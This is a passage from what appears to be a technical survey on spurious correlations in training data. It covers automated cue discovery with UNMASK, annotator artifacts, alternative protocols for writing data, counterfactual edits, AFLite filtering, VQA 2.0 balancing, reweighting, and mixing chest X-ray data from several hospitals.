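1. **Proposal.** A language model reads small batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns that the task does not logically require. For each pattern, it writes a description and a program that returns true or false.
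2. **Statistical filtering.** A second language model checks the programs, and the first repairs faulty ones. UNMASK merges near-duplicates, tests whether each pattern predicts a label, and repeats the test on separate data. For MultiNLI, 625 suggestions shrank to 172 distinct patterns, from which the system selected 10.
3. **Verification.** A language model makes a counterfactual edit that removes the pattern from an example while preserving the correct label. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly, and by more than a minimum amount, UNMASK counts the cue as one the classifier uses.
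4. **Debiasing.** The programs run on the whole training set and produce group labels, which a debiasing method can use in place of human ones.

The third stage is necessary because a model may not use a correlation that exists in the data. It may have learned the core feature well enough to ignore the cue, or it may rely on another cue that tends to occur in the same examples. Of the 10 patterns from MultiNLI, UNMASK confirmed 9 for BERT and 6 for RoBERTa. The three patterns on which the models differed all concerned contradiction, for example a premise with "there" or "is" and a hypothesis with "no". Both models learned from the same data, so statistics computed on the data alone could not have revealed this difference.

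The remaining pattern, which pairs "always" or "every" with "never" or "no", failed the test for both models, but this is weak evidence that they ignore it. Removing the pattern lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points on average, more than removing two of the patterns that passed for BERT. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to confirm the effect.

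In an audit of 100 edits that the system had accepted, 94 preserved the correct label. But an edit can also change other properties of a sentence, and UNMASK often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what each pattern contributes.

Training with the discovered cues raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by up to 12.58 points, to 65.0%, and lowered accuracy on MultiNLI's matched test set by no more than 1.2 points. The same method raised RoBERTa's HANS accuracy, which started much higher, by 4.08 points. BERT's HANS accuracy is still closer to chance than to a perfect score, and it varied considerably between training runs.

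Ravuru and Srivastava also applied UNMASK to CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Human annotators had marked mentions of eight identities, but UNMASK was not given these labels. Its patterns recovered six of the identities, missing only "male" and "female". The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults and recovered none. Retraining BERT's last layer with groups from UNMASK raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that an earlier study had reached with human group labels. The evaluation still needed the human labels to measure accuracy for each identity.

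UNMASK can find only patterns that a short program can express. These include length and formatting, which word counts miss, but not topic, style or most kinds of meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first two stages on a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. In the part about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidates survived. The researchers could not tell whether that part contained no cues or only cues that their programs could not express.

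### Deciding whether a cue is spurious

Verification can show that a model uses a pattern, but not whether the model should stop using it. The pattern with the largest effect on CivilComments was the presence of words like "idiot" and "stupid". UNMASK classed it as spurious, along with mentions of race and religion, although insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic. It did so because the instructions were to find patterns that the task does not logically require. Insults fit that description, as "amazing" does in film reviews, because they can also appear in harmless comments, for instance in a quotation.

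The same problem affects tools for automatically separating spurious words from genuine ones. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) first collected the words a sentiment classifier attended to most. They then looked for words that mattered in one dataset but not in another, as "Spielberg" matters for films but not for restaurants. This also picks out legitimate words like "delicious", so they replaced each word with close substitutes and kept the words whose replacement changed the classifier's accuracy. In one product review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

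People then checked the 50 highest-ranked words after each step. For film reviews, the share they accepted as shortcuts rose from 2% to 4% and then to 32%. For restaurant reviews, it rose from 18% to 30% and then to 56%. Even so, a developer who removed every word on the final film list would mostly have removed words that people did not consider shortcuts.

Researchers disagree about whether a person must make the final decision. Müller and colleagues consider human judges unavoidable, because a model learns statistics from its dataset and little about the world beyond it. That argument is weaker for language models, which have also learned from other text. Moayeri and colleagues think automation could replace the person in their method where cost matters, but they prefer to let people decide which cues a model should ignore. Drenkow and colleagues likewise let experts decide whether a high-risk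 attribute is a flaw or a reasonable feature. Age, for instance, may be a legitimate sign of cancer risk.

The choice of cues affects which errors the finished model makes. With one of the debiasing methods that Ravuru and Srivastava tested on CivilComments, the model that used cues from UNMASK wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments than the model that used cues from PMI, but it missed more toxic ones. Both differences held for comments about each of the eight identities, which include religious and sexual identities.

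## Preventing cues while the data are written

If a cue never enters the dataset, nobody has to find or remove it later. Several teams have therefore tried to change how annotators write examples. They aimed to build test sets that a model cannot pass by taking a shortcut, and training sets that produce models that do not take shortcuts. Most of these attempts made progress on the test sets but little on the training sets.

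### How annotators introduce cues

Annotators imitate the examples in their instructions. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined the instructions for 14 language datasets, mostly for question answering. For each dataset, they identified the most common wording pattern in the instruction examples, such as starting a question with "How long". On average, this pattern appeared in 73% of the instruction examples and about 60% of the examples annotators wrote.

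Some of these patterns may be the natural way to ask such questions. To check, Parmar and colleagues ran a small experiment in which ten graduate students wrote questions, with and without examples in the instructions. For questions about the duration of events, "How long" made up 68% of the questions with examples and 38% without. For a task about working out who or what a text refers to, "What is the name" made up 32% with examples and 8% without.

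A pattern like "How long" narrows the data, although it is not a spurious cue because it does not reveal the answer. Many questions in DROP, a dataset that requires counting and arithmetic, ask "how many" yards, points or field goals. A model trained only on questions of this form scored 75.7 on new ones and 31.8 on all other questions, on a scale where 100 means every answer is correct. When trained on the full set, the same model scored 76.0 and 78.9. The first model therefore did worse on the other questions because it had seen none like them in training, not because they were harder.

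Individual annotators also have recognizable styles, and a few people often write much of a dataset. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) report that one person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. When they added the annotator's identity to BERT's input for each question, its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. The annotator's identity is therefore a potential cue, like the hospital in the pneumonia scans.

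Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on questions by groups of five people who had written none of the training questions. In all five groups, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random split of the same size. On MultiNLI, which has 380 annotators and about 400,000 examples, the change ranged from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 2.5.

Models may do worse on new annotators' questions because the style is unfamiliar or because the questions are harder. To separate the two, Geva and colleagues took the examples of one prolific annotator at a time and moved 10% to 30% of them from the test set into the training set. Accuracy on that person's remaining OpenBookQA questions rose by 10 to 20 points, so unfamiliar style explained much of the low accuracy. They recommend using different annotators for the training and test sets.

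Annotators also take shortcuts. Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, collected 1,225 multiple-choice reading questions from 73 workers and logged the workers' time and keystrokes. Signs of low effort included finishing quickly, copying from the passage and entering the correct answer first. Models given only part of the input, such as the question without the passage, tended to do better on questions written by workers who showed more of these signs.

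Such questions also seem to make worse training data. A model trained on questions from the third of workers who ranked highest on a combined measure of low effort scored 83.4% on everyone else's questions, compared with 86.9% for a model trained on questions from randomly chosen workers. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because moving the low-effort questions into the training set makes the test set harder. Malaviya and colleagues looked for conditions that encourage low effort, but neither passage length nor the number of questions a worker had already written predicted it.

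### Changing the writing task

*New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki et al., 2020) compared the MultiNLI writing task with four alternatives. For each version, about ten professional annotators produced 8,500 training examples. One alternative used a whole paragraph as the premise. Two others pre-filled the text boxes with a sentence for annotators to edit, either the premise itself or a similar sentence from Wikipedia. In the last, annotators saw two similar premises and wrote sentences that were true, or false, of only the first.

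The table gives results for RoBERTa. The expert-written test covers a range of reasoning skills, and a score of 0 corresponds to guessing. The last column gives the model's average score on eight other language tasks after the team trained it further on them. Without any NLI data, that average was 67.3.

| Writing task | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Expert-written test | Average on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
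| Original | 57.9% | 40.5 | 72.2 |
| Paragraph as premise | 48.3% | 31.7 | 70.3 |
| Edit the premise | 40.4% | 35.5 | 69.6 |
| Edit a similar sentence | 45.1% | 33.9 | 70.3 |
| Two premises (two labels only) | 56.9% | Not tested | 69.2 |

All four alternatives weakened the links between single words and labels. When annotators edited the premise, the link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared, and no equally strong link took its place.

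All four alternatives, however, were worse training data than the original. They lowered the average score on other tasks, which measures general usefulness rather than reliance on a shortcut, but they also lowered scores on the expert-written test. Bowman and colleagues suggest that an open-ended task encourages creativity that is valuable in training, and they regard the artifacts as a tolerable side effect. Editing didn't save time either, since annotators took three to four minutes per prompt in every version.

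### A linguist in the loop

In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) had linguists revise the rules as the data came in, whereas those alternatives fixed the rules before the writing began. Each of three groups of 30 to 37 crowdworkers wrote 3,500 NLI examples a week for five weeks. One group worked without help from linguists, the second followed the linguists' rules, and the third could also discuss the task with the linguists in a chatroom.

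After each week, the linguists read samples of the new data, looked for words that predicted a label, and tested models trained on the data collected so far. For the next week, they banned five to seven more words under each label. They also offered small bonuses for optional challenges, such as writing a hypothesis that shares no content words with its premise.

The rules produced harder data. The team took a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI and tested it on new examples whose labels other workers had checked. By the fifth week, the model scored 87% on examples from the group without linguists, 82% on the second group's and 84% on the chat group's. Hypothesis-only accuracy rose in all three groups as the training data grew, but less in the two groups with linguists.

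Parrish and colleagues found no evidence that training on the harder data produced better models. Models trained on the three groups' data were about equally accurate on ANLI, a dataset of deliberately difficult examples, and on MultiNLI texts from other sources. Some HANS scores improved after the linguists introduced challenges about word overlap, but the improvement was statistically significant only for a model already trained on MultiNLI. The benefit therefore seems limited to the weaknesses the linguists targeted.

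The chatroom had no measurable effect on the data, though it nearly doubled the linguists' hours. Including the linguists' time, each example cost 31% more in the second group than in the first, and 59% more in the chat group. Workers attempted the optional challenges in only 29% of examples in the second group and 21% in the chat group, so larger bonuses might have had a stronger effect.

### Live feedback on artifacts

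*Real-Time Visual Feedback to Guide Benchmark Creation* (Arunkumar, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) describes VAIDA, a system that gives annotators feedback before they submit an example. It calculates a quality score with seven parts. Some concern the example alone, such as how similar the hypothesis is to the premise. Others compare it with the existing dataset, such as whether its wording is already common under the same label. The screen shows each part as a red, yellow or green light, with an explanation of the problem.

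The annotator can then rewrite the sentence or use AutoFix, which finds the word with the most influence on a model's output and replaces it. That word may be a cue, but it may also be what makes the label correct, so replacing it automatically could make the label wrong. A second person, called the analyst, accepts, rejects or modifies each submission.

In the study, 23 people acted as crowdworkers and eight as analysts. They were software developers, testing managers and students, and they used different versions of the system for 10 or 15 minutes at a time. The level of artifacts fell by 45.8%, and participants reported less effort and frustration than with an ordinary interface. However, artifacts were measured with the same score that participants saw and were trying to improve, so the fall is not independent evidence that the examples contained fewer cues.

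The participants wrote 345 examples, which Arunkumar and colleagues used to test models, not train them. On the most heavily modified examples, performance fell by 31.3% for BERT and 15.0% for GPT-3, a much larger language model. Analysts had altered those examples with TextFooler, a program that changes words to mislead a model, so the drop may come from TextFooler rather than the absence of artifacts.

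### Writing against a model

Adversarial data collection rewards annotators for writing examples that a model gets wrong. The best-known NLI dataset of this kind is ANLI (Adversarial NLI), which otherwise follows the MultiNLI procedure. In experiments by Bowman and colleagues, RoBERTa trained on 1.1 million pairs, including ANLI's training pairs, scored 61.5% on ANLI and 90.1% on MultiNLI. The ANLI score may be lower partly because annotators wrote ANLI examples specifically to fool RoBERTa.

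The same experiments suggest that ANLI is no better than MultiNLI as training data. RoBERTa scored 39.8 on the expert-written test after training on 8,500 pairs from the ANLI collection, and 44.6 after training on the same number from MultiNLI. However, the ANLI collection includes all the SNLI and MultiNLI training pairs, so most of the 8,500 pairs drawn from it were ordinary ones, and the result is weak evidence about adversarial writing.

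In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions either to fool a model or in the usual way. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on a varied collection of questions from other domains. One plausible reason is that annotators who look for a model's mistakes concentrate on its weaknesses and write fewer questions of other kinds.

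### Counterfactual rewriting

Annotators can make counterfactual edits to existing examples instead of writing new ones. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), Mechanical Turk workers edited 2,500 film reviews and 2,500 SNLI pairs. They had to make a different label correct, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes.

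For each SNLI pair, workers edited the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, then did the same with the premise, which gave four new pairs. For example, one premise was "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise", and its hypothesis was "The man has no glasses", a contradiction. A worker changed the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses", an entailment. Other workers checked the labels, and the team discarded about 9% of the data. The project cost $10,778.

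The method's main advantage is that editors only need to know what makes a label correct and do not have to notice the spurious cue. Someone who turns an unfavourable review of a horror film into a favourable one has no reason to delete "horror", so the word appears with both labels. Similarly, when an editor changes only the premise, the same hypothesis appears with a new label. On ordinary SNLI pairs, a hypothesis-only classifier scored 60.2% after training on 8,300 original pairs, but 44.0% after training on the same number of pairs, most of them edited.

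The first results for film reviews were promising. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on 3,400 reviews, either all original or half original and half edited, and tested it on other kinds of text:

| Test data | Original reviews only | Half original, half edited |
|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Amazon product reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

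The earlier NLI experiments tested models only on SNLI and its edited versions. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, therefore used MultiNLI to test models trained on the same edited data. They trained RoBERTa separately on the full set of 8,300 original and edited pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone. Training on the full set gave better results than training on the originals alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs.

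Edited pairs repeat most of the text they start from, so they are less varied. Huang and colleagues counted about 42,500 different four-word sequences in the edited dataset and 60,200 in the ordinary dataset of the same size. Since editing an example takes about as long as writing a new one, they saw no clear reason to pay crowdworkers for edits as training data.

### Why the edits fell short

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. Suppose the premise describes two children eating pizza, and an editor makes the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking". Changing "two" to "three" would also have worked. The edited pair teaches the model that the verb matters but not that the number does, because "two" appears with both labels.

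The effect is easy to see in a version of the earlier example with one cue. Let an example have two core features and a cue, all with the same sign as the label $y$, and let the editor reverse only the first core feature:

$$(a_1 y,\; a_2 y,\; b y)\ \text{with label } y \quad \longrightarrow \quad (-a_1 y,\; a_2 y,\; b y)\ \text{with label } -y$$

Across the two examples, the first core feature always agrees with the label, while the cue and the second core feature each agree half the time. The model therefore learns to ignore the cue, as intended, but it also learns to ignore the second core feature. Joshi and He proved for a linear model with noise that editing too small a part of the core features can be worse than not editing at all.

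To test this on real data, they sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples, half of them edited, and they compared the results with training on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs:

| Training data | Test: replaced words | Test: inserted words | Test: changed quantities | Test: negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
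| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on examples with replaced or inserted words improved performance on edits of the same type but reduced it on the other types shown. Training on replaced phrases worked better, probably because that category is broad enough to include many of the others. When Joshi and He mixed more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MultiNLI rose.

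The benefit of edited data also depends on the number of examples. Edited data gave better results on MultiNLI than ordinary SNLI pairs below about 2,000 examples but worse results above that, which fits the null result of Huang and colleagues at 8,300. Film reviews may have benefited more because reversing a review usually means changing every opinion in it, while changing one word is often enough in NLI. Looser edits might also add variety. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to generate such edits, which outperformed human edits for sentiment classification in some settings.

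Edits can also strengthen existing cues. The edit about the man's glasses turned a contradiction into an entailment by removing "no", so of the two hypotheses, only the contradiction contains "no". Joshi and He found that across the dataset, hypotheses with a negation were contradictions even more often after editing. In their tests on MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary SNLI pairs and 55.7% after training on edited data. Editing also made high word overlap a stronger sign of entailment.

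### Edited examples as tests

The lack of variety does less harm in a test set, because the model does not learn from it. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT trained on the full SNLI training set scored 90.4% on ordinary test pairs but 54.3% on pairs with an edited premise. A hypothesis-only classifier with the same training fell from 69.0% to 15.4%. It did worse than guessing because it tended to predict a hypothesis's original label, which is always wrong once an editor has changed the premise to fit a different label.

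Huang and colleagues still recommend counterfactual edits for testing. They cite a project in which experts usually wrote each edit in one to three minutes, so 1,000 examples took 17 to 50 hours. This is practical for a test set, but editing a training set the size of SNLI would take much longer. The experts also need to check the edits for new or stronger cues. If most edited hypotheses containing "no" are still contradictions, a model can get those pairs right by relying on that word.

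## Filtering and balancing a finished dataset

The owners of a finished dataset can still weaken a cue by deleting examples, adding matched ones or changing how much each example counts. A calculation by Gardner and colleagues shows why collecting more examples fails to average out the writers' habits.

### Why more data does not remove a skew

Suppose that the word "amazing" is at first equally common in favourable film reviews (label 1) and unfavourable ones (label 0). A writer thinks of a review. If it contains "amazing" and has label 0, the writer rejects it with probability $r$ and thinks of another. The writer keeps every other review. Half of the reviews with "amazing" have label 1, and all of these survive. The other half have label 0, and only a share $1-r$ of them survives. Therefore

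$$p(y=1 \mid \text{word}) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}}{\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

The probability does not depend on the number of reviews. If the writer rejects one in five such reviews, $r$ is 0.2 and the probability $p$ is 0.556. The share observed in $n$ occurrences of the word has variance $p(1-p)/n$ around this value. Its standard error is about 0.011 after 2,000 occurrences and 0.001 after 200,000, so more data brings the observed share closer to 0.556 rather than 0.5.

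A larger dataset also makes the skew easier to detect. The strict $z$-test for 28,000 words has a threshold of about 4.95. With two labels, the expected value of $z$ is

$$z = \frac{p - \tfrac{1}{2}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4n}}} = 2\sqrt{n}\,\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \approx 0.111\sqrt{n}$$

This reaches 4.95 after roughly 2,000 occurrences, at which point the test would detect the skew about half the time. By 4,000 occurrences, it would almost always detect it.

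Gardner and colleagues suggest only that the outcome is similar, not that people write this way. They add that hiring more writers helps if each has different habits, because the skews then partly cancel. Hiring more writers does not remove skews that come from shared instructions.

### Deleting the easy examples

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, deletes examples that a simple classifier finds easy, so nobody has to name the cue. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it for a dataset of commonsense questions. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, then applied it to SNLI and other datasets. With their SNLI settings, it works as follows:

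1. Train RoBERTa on a random tenth of the training pairs, then set that tenth aside. Use the trained network to turn each remaining pair into a list of numbers.
2. Train a linear classifier on 50,000 of these lists, chosen at random, and have it predict the labels of the rest. Do this 64 times with different random choices.
3. Score each pair by the share of its predictions that were right, counting only the classifiers that did not train on it.
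4. Delete the 10,000 pairs with the highest scores, but none with a score below 0.75.
5. Repeat from step 2 until fewer than 10,000 pairs reach 0.75.

Deleting pairs in batches helps because each deletion changes which of the remaining pairs are easy. When Le Bras and colleagues instead deleted the same number of pairs in one pass with a single model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the remaining pairs, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure.

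The full procedure cut SNLI's training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% on the original data to 62.6% after filtering. The smaller size explains little of this drop, because accuracy was still 88.3% after training on 92,000 random pairs. The accuracy of a version of RoBERTa that saw only the hypotheses fell from 72.0% to 48.5%. The 48.5% may still overstate how much information about the labels remains in the hypotheses, because filtering left many more neutral pairs than contradictions, so guessing the most common label works more often.

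Filtering also improved training in one important respect. Le Bras and colleagues ran a milder version that kept 182,000 pairs and tested the resulting models on the HANS pairs for which the overlap rules give the wrong answer:

| RoBERTa trained on | Rule: any of the premise's words | Rule: any unbroken stretch | Rule: any complete phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 550,000 pairs | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
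| 182,000 filtered pairs | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |
| 182,000 random pairs | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |

The last filtered score varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Filtering still gave the best average for all three rules, even though the algorithm was given no information about word overlap. On seven other groups of test examples, training on the filtered third of the data gave results within three points of training on the full set.

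Filtering was less successful with images. A network trained on a filtered 40% of ImageNet scored 10.4% on a set of unusually difficult photos, compared with 8.5% for a network trained on a random 40% and 20.6% for one trained on the whole collection.

AFLite does not distinguish examples that are easy because of a cue from those that are easy because the network has learned the task. The numbers in step 1 come from a network trained on NLI, which may represent some of the meaning as well as the artifacts. AFLite deleted the pair "A man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand" and "A man smiles", which has high word overlap but is a valid entailment. Agreement with the labels among SNLI's own annotators fell from 88.1% to 77.8% on the filtered data, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove genuinely easy examples.

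Filtering can also keep examples with doubtful labels. One surviving pair, with the premise "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" and the hypothesis "A man giving a speech", is labeled neutral, though many readers would choose entailment. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found that this is a general tendency. They filtered the evaluation sets of four language datasets, using each of 18 models in turn to decide which examples were easy, and annotators had disagreed on a disproportionate number of the surviving examples.

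Their results suggest that filtered data is unreliable for ranking models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the ordinary MultiNLI evaluation set, but none exceeded 45% on the version filtered with the strongest model. The scores were so close together that a few examples could change the order, and the ranking depended heavily on which model was used for filtering. That model was at a particular disadvantage because the filter had removed the examples that were easy for it.

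Filtering can undo balance that writers built into a dataset. WinoGrande's questions were written as twins, which differ slightly and have opposite answers, so that most of the wording appears with both answers. According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), the AFLite filter often deleted only one twin, and slightly more than half of the 12,282 questions in the filtered set have no partner.

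Filtering may still reduce the number of words skewed toward one label. Gardner and colleagues examined SNLI pairs chosen by another method, which sorts examples by how a model's predictions change during training. The pairs it classed as ambiguous had far fewer skewed words than a random sample of the same size. Matching the size is essential because any smaller dataset will have fewer words that pass a significance test. For a word like "nobody", though, removing the skew would remove nearly every example, because only 13 of the SNLI pairs containing it are not contradictions.

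### Adding matched examples

Adding examples avoids that loss. The best-known case is VQA 2.0, a dataset for visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a photo. In the first version of the dataset, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is". A model that always said "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%, because the question writers could see the photo and mostly asked about things in it.

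In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) looked for a second photo for each question. A worker saw the question, its current answer and the 24 photos most similar to the original photo, then chose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new photo. For a yes-or-no question, a successful pair contributes one "yes" and one "no", so the question alone no longer reveals the answer.

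Workers could not find a suitable photo for 22% of the questions. Sometimes the object was too small to appear in similar photos, and sometimes the alternative was rare, as when a question about the colour of a banana needed an answer other than yellow. In about 9% of cases, the most common new answer was the same as the old one. The answers to each type of question still became more varied, with entropy rising by 56% on average.

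| Training data | Test data | Question only | Best model with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 48.2% | 60.4% |
| Original | Balanced | 41.4% | 54.2% |
| Balanced, same size | Balanced | 41.5% | 56.1% |
| Balanced, full size | Balanced | 43.0% | 59.1% |

Balancing the training data without enlarging it raised the image model's accuracy by 1.9 points and barely affected the model that saw only the question. This suggests that the image model had learned to use the photos somewhat more. Having about twice as much data produced the larger improvement, of 3.0 points.

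It is important that Goyal and colleagues kept the original examples. Suppose that a share $p$ of the examples with some word have label 1, and that an editor who leaves the word alone changes the label with probability $s$. Among the edited examples, the share becomes

$$p(1-s) + (1-p)s$$

If the editor always changes the label, a share of 0.556 becomes 0.444, and the edited examples alone are equally skewed in the opposite direction. Combining them with the originals in equal numbers gives exactly 0.5. Gardner and colleagues advise editors to change the label half the time, which can balance the edited examples without the originals. In a set of edited yes-or-no questions, where the label had changed 43% of the time for a typical word, almost no words remained skewed. In edited film reviews, where the label had always changed, skews were about as common as in the originals. The calculation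 assumes that the editor's choice of words is independent of whether the label changes, which Gardner and colleagues doubt human editors can achieve.

### The dilemma of balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that no amount of balancing can remove every spurious correlation and leave something to learn. They start from Gardner and colleagues' premise that any single word can mislead. Their next premise is that the same is true of word combinations. They illustrate it with a toy training set of four reviews:

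| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Favourable |
| very bad | Unfavourable |
| not good | Unfavourable |
| not bad | Favourable |

Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word is informative. A model could classify all four reviews correctly by learning what "not" does. It could also memorize the label of each word pair, such as "very good" as praise, but it would then misclassify "not very good" and have no basis for classifying "good" alone.

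The balanced VQA data contain cues of this kind. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched VQA 2.0 for simple rules that predict an answer from a few words in the question and a few objects in the photo. They found about 1.12 million rules, about 90% of which combined words with objects. For example, when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the photo contains a racket, the answer is "tennis" in 98% of 667 training examples. The second photo paired with a "what sport" question does not weaken this rule, because a photo of a different sport usually has no racket. For a question about the sports field in the background of a photo with a racket, two standard models answered "tennis" instead of the correct "soccer".

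It seems to follow that a dataset builder must balance pairs as well, then triples and longer combinations. Schwartz and Stanovsky's last premise is that this eventually removes the signal. They use the exclusive or (XOR) function, for which the label is 1 if two digits differ and 0 if they match:

| Input | XOR label | Label to add for balance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
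| 1 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the label is the XOR of two digits, neither digit predicts it alone, but the two together determine it. Balancing the pairs means adding each pair again with the opposite label, after which the digits no longer help predict the label. In the same way, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest document leaves nothing to learn from a language dataset. Too little balancing, however, leaves spurious cues in the data. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate amount could remove these cues without destroying the task, and whether any algorithm could find it.

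The first half of the dilemma is better supported than the second. Perfect balance would require every text to appear equally often with each label, including the wrong one, and nobody cleans data that thoroughly. Partial balancing can still be useful, and Schwartz and Stanovsky accept this. They write that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalization, and that a smaller filtered dataset takes less compute to train on. The HANS results for AFLite are an example of better generalization. Any particular pair of words is also rarer than either word alone, so a model has fewer chances to learn a correlation between the pair and a label.

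One argument is that larger models can use rarer cues, which leads to an arms race between filters and models. The best early score on HellaSWAG, another filtered commonsense dataset, was 47%, and a later model reached 93%. On WinoGrande, the best model scored 79.1% at first, compared with 94% for people, according to *WinoWhat* (2025). By 2022 a model had reached 91.2%. The rising scores show that filtered datasets do not stay difficult, but not how much of the improvement came from models using subtler cues and how much from models getting better at the task.

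### Reweighting thousands of words

To balance thousands of words at once, Serrano and colleagues gave each training example $i$ a weight $q_i$, chosen so that the labels would be as even as possible for every word $w$:

$$\frac{\text{total weight of examples with } w \text{ and label } y}{\text{total weight of examples with } w} \approx \frac{1}{|Y|}$$

The reweighting included every word that occurred at least 100 times, or 3,866 words for SNLI. During training, each example's loss was multiplied by its weight. The experiments also used QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, and QQP, where the task is to recognize duplicate questions. A fourth dataset, MultiNLI, had little skew, and the reweighting made it worse, so it was left out of the later tests.

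To test the models, they took the 50 most skewed words for each label and divided the test examples containing them into those with the word's usual label, such as contradiction for "nobody", and those with a different label. A permutation test then gave the probability that the model would do so much better on the usual labels if its errors were spread at random. In the table, skew is the average distance between the label shares for a word, or for a pair of neighbouring words, and the shares expected without a cue. The last column gives the largest $p$-value from three versions of RoBERTa.

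| Dataset | Skew of single words, before and after | Skew of word pairs, before and after | $p$-value, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057, 0.040 | 0.059, 0.122 | 2 × 10⁻²³, 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| QQP | 0.154, 0.047 | 0.215, 0.224 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| QNLI | 0.042, 0.012 | 0.134, 0.173 | 0.05, 0.76 |

Reweighting reduced skew for single words and increased it for word pairs in all three datasets, as Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument would suggest. For SNLI and QQP, the evidence of bias in the models became weaker but remained very strong. Models trained on QNLI showed little evidence of bias before reweighting and none after. Pretraining cannot be the only source of the remaining bias, because smaller networks trained from scratch on the reweighted data showed strong evidence of bias on all three datasets.

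Serrano and colleagues suggest that a model may recover the old single-word cues through the word pairs. Another possible reason is that weighting examples more heavily does not make them more varied, so a model still trains on the same 13 exceptions for "nobody". The rare examples may also be of lower quality. Captions seldom mention someone's favourite thing, so a hypothesis with "favorite" is naturally neutral, and pairs with another label may be odd or mistaken. A further explanation, drawn from Puli and colleagues' point about large margins, is that weights matter less once a network fits all its training examples.

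Like the $z$-test, the $p$-values measure how certain an effect is, not how large it is. Examples with unusual labels may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the word. For SNLI, the reweighting removed only about 30% of the average skew, so the training data was still far from balanced. Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to reduce bias. That conclusion is reasonable for reweighting, but they did not test new examples like those Goyal and colleagues collected.

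### Balancing data from several hospitals

Balancing does better when there is a single known cue. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of combining chest X-rays from two hospitals. Disease rates differ between hospitals, so combining the data makes the hospital a new cue for disease. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the scans in one of their four collections and 1.3% in another. Models can easily recognize the source. A network given the central 8 by 8 pixels of a scan could tell two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy.

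Researchers compared training on one hospital's data with training on two hospitals' data, for every ordered pair of hospitals and nine labels, which gave 108 settings. They always tested on data from both hospitals and measured accuracy separately for sick and healthy patients at each. Adding the second hospital's data lowered the accuracy of the worst group in 47 settings, even though it made the training data more like the test data. In 37 of those, accuracy rose for patients whose label could be guessed correctly from their hospital and fell for the others, which suggests that the models used the hospital as a shortcut.

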